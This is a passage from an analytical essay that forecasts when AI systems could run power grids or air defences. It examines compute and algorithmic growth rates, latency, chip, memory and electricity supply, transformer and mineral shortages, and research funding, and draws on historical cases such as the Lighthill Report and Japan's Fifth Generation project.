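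Better estimates of growth rates would not remove the objection to the anchors. Sarma and colleagues point out that estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, and that forecasters have assumed, not demonstrated, that a model with as much compute would be as capable. Holden Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms but, in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends the method as a way to set limits on the date. This makes sense for a late limit, since training one enormous model is a brute-force approach and someone may find one that needs less compute. But the limit still depends on the growth rates, as the superforecasters' forecast of 2090 shows.

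A newer approach uses measurements of AI instead of the brain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses METR's task horizons to estimate the compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The same method could be used to forecast when AI could control a power grid, but it would need a series of task horizons for control-room work, which METR's software tasks don't provide.

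### One formula for effective compute

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four- to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The growth came from using more chips, running them for longer and buying better ones. The largest training run known to Epoch AI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and produced xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, though newer models may well have used more.

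Estimates disagree more about algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. The newest needed 44 times less compute to match the oldest, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for transformative AI. Later research found that the rate can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where people have already found most of the savings, and hard ones. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year for language models. Companies keep many of their methods secret, which makes the current rate hard to check.

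Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows by a factor *c* each year and efficiency by a factor *a*, then after *t* years effective compute is

*E*(*t*) = *E*(0) × (*c* × *a*)^*t*

and the time it takes to reach *R* times today's level is

*t* = ln *R* / ln(*c* × *a*)

Suppose a model that could run a regional grid through any emergency needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. The number is made up, but the growth rates in the table come from the forecasts and estimates above.

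| Source of the growth rates | Training compute, *c* | Algorithms, *a* | Effective compute per year | Years to 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's expectations in 2020 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Epoch's figures, as used by Crox | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 2.9 |
| Epoch AI (2026) for compute, Whitfill and colleagues for algorithms | 5 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 2.4 |

Counting from the end of 2026, the requirement would be met in 2032 at the slowest rate and in 2029 at the other two. Crox's value for *c* is below the fivefold trend, perhaps because it is also based on companies' plans for the next few years.

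If the true requirement is ten times larger than estimated, the date is 1.8 years later at the slowest growth rate and 0.8 years later at the fastest. An error in the estimated requirement therefore shifts the date less when growth is fast, as long as the growth continues. The formula also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute for small and large models, which may not be true.

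### If compute growth slows

The largest training runs have been growing faster than the supply of chips. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the rate of training compute. Companies can make up the difference for a while by running their chips longer and getting a bigger share of the world's supply, but both have limits.

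Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI estimates that they will reach about nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, a company would usually do better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so growth could slow when runs stop getting longer, although companies could compensate by using more chips at once. Epoch AI also expects that the top companies may have a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years, after which their compute could grow only about as fast as total production.

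Whitfill and colleagues estimate how much a slowdown would delay AI. They assume that the task horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. In their model,

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

Growth here means the yearly change in the logarithm. γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1 per cent rise in effective compute, λ measures how much experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves the growth of the horizon. A slowdown in compute reduces the horizon's growth both directly and by slowing progress in algorithms.

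OpenAI's spending projections, which run to 2030, imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. Under these projections, AI systems reach a one-month task horizon at 50 per cent success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent success, the delay is seven years, because less of the progress towards that milestone happens before the slowdown begins. Running a grid or a missile battery requires far more than 80 per cent reliability, so the delay there could be longer still.

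Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model by comparing different sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The versions within each family share the same algorithms, so differences in their horizons should mostly reflect compute. Horizons rose with compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. The researchers don't consider this decisive, because the test covers only two families and they inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks. The test also doesn't cover the assumption that matters most for the delay, which is that algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute grows.

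The opposing case is that AI systems will do more of the research, so algorithms can keep improving when growth in compute slows. Davidson's model includes this feedback, and Sarma and colleagues note that it can compress the last stages of automating research into a few years under a wide range of assumptions. Whitfill and colleagues exclude runaway feedback from their main model, but in an appendix they add research labour as a second input. Algorithmic progress then slows as much as in the main model only if growth in labour slows along with growth in compute, which may not happen if AI systems supply the labour.

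The table compares the two cases for a requirement of 1,000 times today's effective compute. It starts from fivefold growth in compute and 3.5-fold growth in efficiency. The slowest rate, 1.49-fold, is how fast chip performance per dollar has improved since 2023, so it roughly represents growth if companies stop increasing their spending.

| Growth of compute per year | Years if algorithms slow in proportion | Years if algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold |
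|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2.5-fold | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 1.49-fold | 9.7 | 4.2 |

It is hard to tell from past data which column is right, because compute has grown and algorithms have improved together since 2019. The best recent evidence for the second column is the acceleration in Anthropic's models, which METR attributes mostly to AI's contribution to research. This suggests that research labour matters as well as compute, but companies' compute was also growing quickly at the time, so the finding doesn't show that AI researchers could sustain that pace without more chips for experiments.

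### Running the system in time

A company trains a model once, over months, in a data centre of its choice, but a coordinating system has to run all day, answer before a deadline and sometimes work on whatever computer is at the site. The crossing date for training compute is therefore only the earliest date for a demonstration, and a usable system may take longer.

The total amount of compute is the smaller problem. Cotra's hypothetical model performs 10¹⁶ operations per second when it runs at human speed. A common data-centre chip, the Nvidia H100, can do about 10¹⁵, so ten would be enough in theory, though perhaps a few dozen would be needed in practice. Running the model for a year would take about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and training it would take a hundred billion times as much under the medium-horizon anchor. A utility could easily afford to run several copies, including spares in case one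 fails, even if it could never afford the training.

Response time is harder to improve with more compute. Adding chips lets a system handle more requests at once, but does much less to speed up a single chain of reasoning. A language model typically needs one pass through its network for every token (a word or part of a word), and each pass has to wait for the one before. Cotra notes that people react in about 250 milliseconds, and fighter pilots in closer to 100, so a model would need four to ten passes each second to match them. A model producing 100 tokens a second could write 30,000 tokens of reasoning in the five minutes between two adjustments of a power grid, but only 200 in the two seconds an air defence crew might give it.

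Recent progress has relied heavily on models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since the first such models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. A forecast for a system that has to answer within a second or two should perhaps use the slower rate.

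Local hardware adds another delay. A control room can keep a rack of servers on site, but a drone has only the computer it can carry and power, and an enemy may jam its link to a larger one. If the drone's computer were ten times too slow for the model, closing that gap would take almost six years at the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in data-centre chips' performance per dollar. This is only a rough guide, because a drone is limited more by weight and electricity than by price.

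Developers can also shrink the model. Meta trained versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters on the same text. The smallest needs about a fiftieth as much compute per token as the largest, but in the comparison by Whitfill and colleagues, smaller models also had shorter task horizons. Training a small model for longer makes up some of the difference but uses more training compute.

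Another solution is to leave the fastest decisions to conventional software. Such software already handles routine grid dispatch by solving "mixed integer" problems, such as which power stations to switch on. Hernandez and Brown, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, found that better methods alone halved the time to solve a standard set of these problems about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017, a total speed-up of nearly 700,000 times. A large model could set the goals and limits every few minutes while this software makes the adjustments in between. An air defence could divide the work the same way, but if the enemy did something the software wasn't built for, the large model might have only seconds to detect the change and revise the plan.

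## How the dates depend on materials, components and electricity

Training compute can keep growing fivefold a year only if factories make enough chips and memory and data centres can get enough electricity. A shortage of any of these could delay the first AI system able to run a power grid or air defences. The machines it would coordinate depend on separate supply chains, which provide motors, batteries and sensors for drones, and transformers, switches and meters for grids. A demonstration needs few of these parts, so shortages of them mainly delay large-scale use.

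### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examines whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. At that pace, the largest training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-4. The report considers four possible limits and estimates the largest run each would allow.

| Limit | Estimate for 2030 | Largest training run, FLOP |
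|---|---|---|
| Electricity, one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity, several sites linked | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰, median 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (each training step waits for the last) | Speed of 2024 hardware | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

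Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible. It expected electricity to run short first, then chips. It left open whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

Epoch AI based its electricity estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 chips needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI expected US data centres to have some 90 gigawatts by 2030, including 30 for AI, and thought one company might be able to use 8 gigawatts for a single run.

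So far, training compute has grown as fast as forecast. Fourfold yearly growth from GPT-4 in March 2023 gives about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by mid-2025, roughly what Grok 4 used. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 would then require only threefold growth a year. Electricity was also close to the projected path in 2025. Epoch AI's *Power Demands of Frontier AI Training* put US power capacity for AI that year at about 5 gigawatts, compared with 3 gigawatts for all of North America at the end of 2023.

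The more compute a coordinating system needs, the more likely these limits are to delay it. Suppose it needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year for three years, they provide a 43-fold gain, and the training run has to grow only 23-fold, to about 10²⁸ FLOP. That is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for a single site. If the system needs a million times today's effective compute, it would arrive in late 2031 at the fastest growth rates, with a training run of about 10³⁰ FLOP. That exceeds Epoch AI's median estimate of what the chip supply would allow, so a shortage could easily delay the system.

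### Packaging and memory

An AI chip consists of processors joined to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep them busy. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, joins the two in a packaging process called CoWoS. In 2024 Epoch AI identified packaging and HBM as the main limits on chip production. Making the processors was less of a constraint, since the Nvidia H100s expected that year would take only about 5 per cent of TSMC's capacity on the relevant production lines.

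Industry estimates suggest that TSMC's packaging capacity grew about sevenfold in three years, near the top of Epoch AI's forecast range of 30 to 100 per cent a year. TSMC could package 14,000 to 15,000 wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) a month in December 2023. It expected to reach about 34,000 by the end of 2024 and planned to expand 60 per cent a year through 2026, which implies about 87,000. *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, from Tom's Hardware, gives industry estimates of over 106,000 for 2026, with a target of 227,000 for 2027.

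Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that packaging was still scarce because demand had grown even faster than supply. By July 2026 TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much new equipment as it had first planned. A forecaster who predicted in 2024 that packaging would stay scarce would have been right, but wrong to infer that compute would stop growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. That is slightly below the threefold growth needed for the 2030 run.

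Memory production may take longer to expand. According to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90 per cent of the world's DRAM, the working memory of computers and the basis of HBM. A new plant costs $15–20 billion and typically takes several years to start production. Newer kinds of HBM also use larger chips with more layers, which take up more factory capacity. CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026) reports that Samsung has already sold all the HBM4 (the current generation) it will make in 2027.

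SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that long-term agreements cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. CNews describes SK Hynix's output as practically sold out until 2029, but Ganglani's figure comes from the company's own presentation and leaves more capacity for new buyers.

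Memory makers benefit when customers and investors expect a long shortage, so their forecasts should be discounted somewhat. IDC (2026), a market research firm, describes supply as "more controlled than constrained", with manufacturers deliberately limiting output. The market can also reverse quickly. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* reports that the industry had 31 weeks of unsold memory in early 2023. A forecast that extended that glut to 2026 would have been badly wrong, and extending today's shortage to 2030 means projecting over a longer period. Plants ordered during a shortage open years later, when demand may have fallen, and CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* reports that this makes manufacturers wary of building too much.

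The memory shortage affects drones and control rooms too, because manufacturers are moving production from ordinary DRAM to HBM. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* cites a Samsung executive's estimate that HBM could rise from 20 per cent of DRAM production in 2026 to nearly 30 per cent in 2027, and a JP Morgan report that DRAM prices will have risen 400 per cent between 2024 and the end of 2026. That increase matters little for a missile battery, but it may make low-cost drones expensive if they need enough memory to run a capable model.

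### Electricity for data centres

A developer can build a gas or solar plant in under two years, but connecting it to customers often takes longer. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI put the average wait for a US grid connection at about five years and the time to complete a transmission line at about ten. Money is a smaller obstacle. Epoch AI estimated that power infrastructure for a training run in 2030 would cost about 40 per cent as much as the chips.

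Some companies try to avoid the wait by generating electricity on site. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* argues that this only partly solves the problem, because on-site plants use many of the same scarce turbines and other components. RAND estimates that disruptions to key generation equipment could leave 7 to 31 per cent less capacity available by 2030. The estimates come from illustrative scenarios, and RAND doesn't say how likely the disruptions are.

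Even the worst of these scenarios might delay a training run by only a few months. If compute falls by a share *s* and then grows by a factor *g* each year, it takes

delay = ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln *g*

years to return to the original level. A loss of 31 per cent costs about three months when compute grows fivefold a year, and five months when it grows 2.5-fold. A lasting slowdown, like the one Whitfill and colleagues modelled, would cost years instead.

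### Minerals and parts for unmanned systems

Small drones usually have electric motors with magnets made from rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Adding dysprosium or terbium helps the magnets keep their strength when hot. Thermal cameras often use germanium lenses, many radars use gallium compounds, and most lithium-ion batteries contain graphite. China has placed export controls on germanium, gallium, graphite and some rare earths, but has suspended some of these controls during its trade truce with the United States.

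| Chinese control | What it covers | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exports to the US, December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licensing, April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| Wider controls, October 2025 | Five more rare earths, some processing technology, and some lithium-battery and graphite materials | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

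The suspension of the 2024 ban helps civilian buyers more than military ones. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund says that China still requires general licensing and still prohibits exports to US military users. A US power company can therefore apply for Chinese gallium or germanium, while a manufacturer of military drones has to find another supplier or use existing stocks.

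The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* confirms the two-month pause on the October measures, and Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the April licensing continues. Officials decide on those licences case by case, so a motor manufacturer can't know in advance how long it will wait. Neither article gives a typical delay, and VOA gives none for gallium or germanium, so a forecaster can identify the dependence on China but has little basis for estimating how many months of delay it could cause.

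Evidence on China's market share is also uneven. Global Rift says that China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) puts China's share at 91 per cent of refining and 94 per cent of magnet production, but names no source for either figure. It says China has a "quasi-monopoly" on gallium, germanium and antimony but gives no percentages. Replacing China as a supplier of magnets would probably take years, because a manufacturer elsewhere needs both a magnet factory and a supply of refined metal.

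### Transformers, switches and meters

Transformers change the voltage of electricity so it can travel long distances and enter homes and factories safely. Large ones are often custom-built from copper and a special steel, and US factories met only 20 per cent of the country's demand in 2025, according to RMI's *Solving the Gridlock*. The steel itself has only one US producer, Cleveland-Cliffs, according to National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*.

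Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* reports a survey from the second quarter of 2025 in which buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid. Switchgear, the equipment that disconnects and protects parts of the network, took 44 weeks. According to S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026), the chief executive of Hitachi Energy, the largest transformer manufacturer, said in January 2026 that waits could still reach 40 months. RAND lists metering parts among the most vulnerable components of data centres' own power systems but gives no waiting time for them.

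Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker quoted by Power Magazine, denies that there is a shortage. He says he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after a customer approves the drawings, and blames utilities for buying only from familiar suppliers. He has an interest in saying so, and many utilities have good reasons to test new suppliers carefully. But if he is even partly right, utilities could avoid some of the delay by buying from more suppliers, even if no new factories are built.

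Siemens Energy and Eaton also expect to start production at new US plants in 2027, and Hitachi Energy's new plant in Virginia should become the country's largest by 2028. Even so, a Johns Hopkins study predicts acute shortages by 2030. It estimates a transformer shortfall of nearly 15 per cent if electricity demand grows quickly, with data centres causing up to two-thirds of the expected equipment shortages (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*).

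An earlier version of the study, Yao and Dvorkin (2026), *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, explains the method. The researchers projected how much equipment new power stations, new customers and ageing networks would need, then compared the metal in that equipment with likely supplies. In their projection, copper runs short first, from 2027. They used metal because manufacturers keep much of their production data private, so the model could miss a shortage of factory space or skilled workers. The 2030 figure is therefore a conditional estimate from one model, and it is too early to check it against events.

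### First demonstrations and use in quantity

An AI system could run an existing regional grid for one night without new transformers. It would need measurements from the network and switches it could operate remotely, so a utility would probably choose a region that already had both. Extending the system to older networks would mean installing sensors, communications equipment and remote-controlled switches at thousands of sites, and a 44-week wait for switchgear could delay that work repeatedly.

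A shortage of large power transformers causes a much longer delay than the same percentage shortage of compute, because transformer factories expand more slowly. Power Magazine cites an estimate that US supplies of these transformers fell 30 per cent short of demand in 2025. If output grew 10 per cent a year, an illustrative rate, and demand stayed level, closing the gap would take almost four years. With compute growing fivefold a year, a gap of the same size would close in less than three months.

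Equipment shortages could also bring automated control into use sooner. A utility that can't buy another transformer may want software that gets more from the ones it has. Yao and Dvorkin tested dynamic rating, which lets a transformer carry more power when conditions keep it cool, and found that it partly relieved the shortage. Adjusting transformer limits across a whole region calls for a coordinating system, so utilities short of equipment might adopt one earlier than we would expect from the supply of parts alone.

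Routine use of drones differs from a demonstration mainly in how many are needed. Twenty drones with four motors each need 80 motors, which a laboratory could buy from existing stock even if China stopped all magnet exports. A force of 100,000 drones needs 400,000 motors, plus replacements for lost drones. Export controls are therefore unlikely to delay the first swarm that divides targets among its members, but they could limit how many swarms an army has and how long it can keep them flying in a war.

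Some shortages could also delay a first demonstration. The clearest case is an AI system that needs a training run near the limits of chip or electricity supply. An air defence test could be held up too, if it needs a new radar or interceptor containing a mineral the manufacturer can't obtain. A developer who needs only a few parts can often pay more, use old stock or take them from another project, so these delays should usually be shorter than those ordinary buyers face.

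## How the dates depend on research funding

A developer with enough money can usually find scarce parts, but ideas are harder to buy. Funding affects a forecast in three ways: it pays for progress, it can run out before the work is done, and the hope of getting it gives researchers a reason to promise early dates.

### What more effort buys

Economists often describe research with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. If *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *R* is research effort, then

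yearly improvement in *A* = *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Research effort combines the work of researchers with the compute they use to run experiments and AI assistants. λ measures how much faster progress becomes when effort increases. It is normally below 1, partly because two teams may spend months on the same idea. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model of a compute slowdown.

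Doubling research effort multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. If λ is 0.5, progress becomes 41 per cent faster, but the gain fades as researchers reach the harder problems sooner. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, research effort has had to keep growing to maintain steady progress.

The ratio λ/β is the return to research effort. When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so researchers can estimate it without knowing λ or β. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year. They assume that effort also triples, because staff at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold. This gives a return of about 1. If a company's effort were permanently double what it would otherwise have been,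 its algorithms would eventually be twice as efficient, but they would not keep improving twice as fast.

The estimate is rough. One of the studies they cite puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year, which would make the return 2.1.

### A project with half the money

Suppose a public laboratory plans to start work in January 2027 on an AI system to restart a regional grid after a blackout, and expects to finish in ten years with a constant budget. Before work begins, the government halves the budget. If half the money buys half the effort, the project takes 2^λ times as long. The values of λ here are assumptions, because the return of 1 gives only the ratio of λ to β.

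| Assumed λ | Pace with half the funding | Time needed | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84% | 11.9 years | Late 2038 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 14.1 years | Early 2041 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 years | January 2047 |

β doesn't affect the result, because the laboratory has to solve the same series of increasingly hard problems either way. If λ is 0.5 and the cut comes after five years, the remaining five years of work take seven, and the project finishes in early 2039. The real delay could be longer if experienced staff leave and the laboratory has to train new ones.

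A budget cut matters much less to a company whose research effort triples every year. If the company loses half its effort but then resumes tripling, it regains its earlier level in ln 2/ln 3 years, or less than eight months, and its algorithms are delayed by no more than that. A single cut is therefore a much bigger risk to a small public project with flat funding than to the general trend in AI, unless it also stops the growth in research effort.

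### Paying AI to do research

Companies now spend part of their research money on AI agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff using chatbots for short pieces of code from 2023 to 2025, before agents began to write whole files. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At that rate, a researcher would spend about $150,000 over 250 working days.

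Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities to calculate how much AI progress would have to speed up research for that progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the index by about 0.065 points. If the return to effort is 1, each one-point rise in the index would have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9 per cent since coding agents were launched.

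At 9 per cent, the feedback adds to progress, but each round is smaller than the last. A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms eventually leads to another 0.6 per cent, which leads to another 0.3 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect has been growing, so it could still pass the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain because it depends on the return to effort. If the return were 2.1 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and AI research would already have passed it. But the return may be lower than 1, because total effort may be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

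The 9 per cent figure depends on what engineers say about their own productivity. In a METR survey, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI, while Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview. But in a 2025 randomised METR trial cited by Sarma and colleagues, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools while believing they had been 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but that doesn't make self-reports more reliable.

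METR has also compared AI with human researchers on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain took a person about 16 hours and cost about $2,500, and that most of that time went to ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models a highly optimised version and a compute budget of up to $10,000. AI agents' contributions have been small so far.

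That starting point may have been unusually hard for AI. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest, to reflect the common observation that agents make only the easy improvements. Few of those remain after 82 steps. A new area, such as restarting a grid, may have many more, so agents could speed up a first demonstration more than the later work of making the system reliable.

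Faster AI research also might not make AI any better at running control rooms. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that affect the rest of the economy. AI could become much better at shortening training runs without becoming much better at running a control room during a rare storm.

### When funders lose confidence

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was receiving a growing number of applications for AI research. Its chairman asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent view. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he concluded that no part of AI had yet had the major impact its researchers had promised. He thought machine translation had used up enormous sums with very little useful result.

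Lighthill blamed much of the disappointment on the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in possibilities as a problem gets larger. There are about 3.6 million ways to assign ten interceptors to ten missiles, one each. For twenty of each, there are more than two billion billion. A faster computer barely helps a program that checks every possibility. Lighthill found that AI programs worked only when people had built in a lot of knowledge about the particular problem.

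He also compared AI with ordinary engineering. An automatic landing system built with classical control methods already landed large aircraft better than people did. The regulator had certified it after requiring a failure rate below one in ten million. A 1960 forecast that machines would land airliners would therefore have come true without AI.

Scientists were still writing to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and one exceeding human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill suggested comparing such claims with how earlier predictions had turned out.

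According to the introduction to a later reprint, the report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the council, which lasted almost a decade. AI research did not stop entirely, and Lighthill had supported work on automation and on computer models of the brain. The next attempt at a major British programme began with a review in September 1982. Someone who made a ten-year forecast in 1972 by extrapolating the growth in applications would not have foreseen that most of those years would pass with little new support.

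### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The Japanese government, by contrast, funded an AI programme for eleven years, and the forecast still failed. JIPDEC, a Japanese computing centre, expected in its *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) that a new kind of computer would be in wide use in the 1990s. People would talk to these computers in everyday language, and the computers would reason from stored knowledge. JIPDEC hoped they would help Japan save energy, care for an ageing population and compete internationally.

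The engineering target was much more specific. Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, relays an account by Koichi Furukawa, who had helped plan the project. After ten years of work, the project was meant to produce a prototype with 1,000 processors that could make 100 million to one billion logical inferences per second. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) spent about 8 billion yen in the first three years, 22 billion in the next four and 21 billion in the three after that. An extra year for evaluation and improvements brought the total to about 54 billion yen, which Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts to $417 million.

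The researchers built five models of the machine, with up to 512 processors, according to IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. Furukawa still hoped that a machine in one large cabinet could reach a billion inferences per second by about 2000. The prototypes were therefore fairly close to the technical target. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) praised the enormous gains from running many processors in parallel.

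The project's technology never came into wide use. A June 1992 New York Times article, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The industry had moved in a different direction during the project's ten years. MITI offered the software free to anyone.

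Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist whose work had influenced the project, thought it had met its technological goals. But he had hoped for proof that its approach was better than the alternatives, and for commercial products well on their way. The applications showed only that the approach was practical. He attributed this mainly to researchers developing the applications in an artificial setting, rather than leaving the work to people who needed them. The same could happen with a grid system that engineers build without involving dispatchers.

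The project delivered a demonstration roughly on schedule, but not routine service. More money might have paid for a larger prototype, but it would not have made customers want the machine.

### Forecasts that win budgets

MITI was seeking a budget for the project while preparing to announce its plans at an international conference in October 1981. Forecasters in this position have to persuade a finance ministry that the work is worth paying for, so they gain little by adding that there is, say, a 70 per cent chance nobody will use the result. If they are too cautious, the money may go to a rival with a more exciting date. They may also have moved to other jobs by the time anyone can check the forecast.

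A forecaster who expects to be graded with a Brier score has a reason to include the chance that the project fails, loses its funding or produces something that nobody buys. JIPDEC's plan would also have been hard to score because it was exact about the machine but vague about the benefits to society, which were the main reason to spend public money on it.

Vague goals also let people disagree about whether a project failed. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that critics were wrong to blame the project for a lack of commercial results, because its main purpose was basic research for the international community. Furukawa's account gives this some support, describing a shift in national policy from catching up with foreign industry towards contributing to science. But JIPDEC had also listed international competition among the needs the new computers would meet,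 and a commercial success would surely have counted in the project's favour.

A forecast can also help to bring about what it predicts. Suppose a project would take ten years with its expected budget, but its leader promises to finish it in seven. If a government doubles the budget because of that promise and λ is 0.5, the project takes 7.1 years. The forecast is then almost right, although it was too optimistic for the original budget.

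A forecast made in one country can also increase research funding in others. According to the New York Times article, fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project led American companies to form a research consortium in Texas and helped prompt a large Defense Department programme on intelligent machines. Japan's forecast therefore increased AI research even though the project's computers never came into wide use.

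A pessimistic forecast can also come true partly because it discourages funding. Lighthill wrote that the 1970s were the wrong decade to begin research on teaching machines that used natural language. If funders followed that advice, a lack of progress by 1980 would not show that he had been right about how difficult the research was.

### Private investment and public projects

AI companies depend heavily on investors' expectations. Cunningham and colleagues report that the companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but that outside investment pays for much of their spending. Sarma and colleagues regard this investment as useful evidence for forecasters because investors lose money if they are wrong. That is reasonable, but investors also read forecasts, so a forecaster who moves a date earlier because investment has risen may be counting the same optimism twice.

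AI funding is far larger than in the 1980s. Sarma and colleagues cite a CNBC report from February 2025 that the largest technology companies planned to spend more than $300 billion that year. That is over 700 times what Japan spent on the Fifth Generation project in eleven years, before adjusting for inflation. The comparison exaggerates the difference in research spending, since much of the companies' money pays for data centres that also serve customers.

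A power grid or an air defence would benefit from better general models, but a utility or defence ministry would still have to pay for simulators, trials and connections to old equipment. Total private AI investment is weak evidence of whether they will. Defence budgets are also hard to interpret, because spending on "autonomy" can include buying drones as well as research into how they coordinate. Buying a thousand more drones that each need a pilot would increase the total without bringing a coordinating system any closer.

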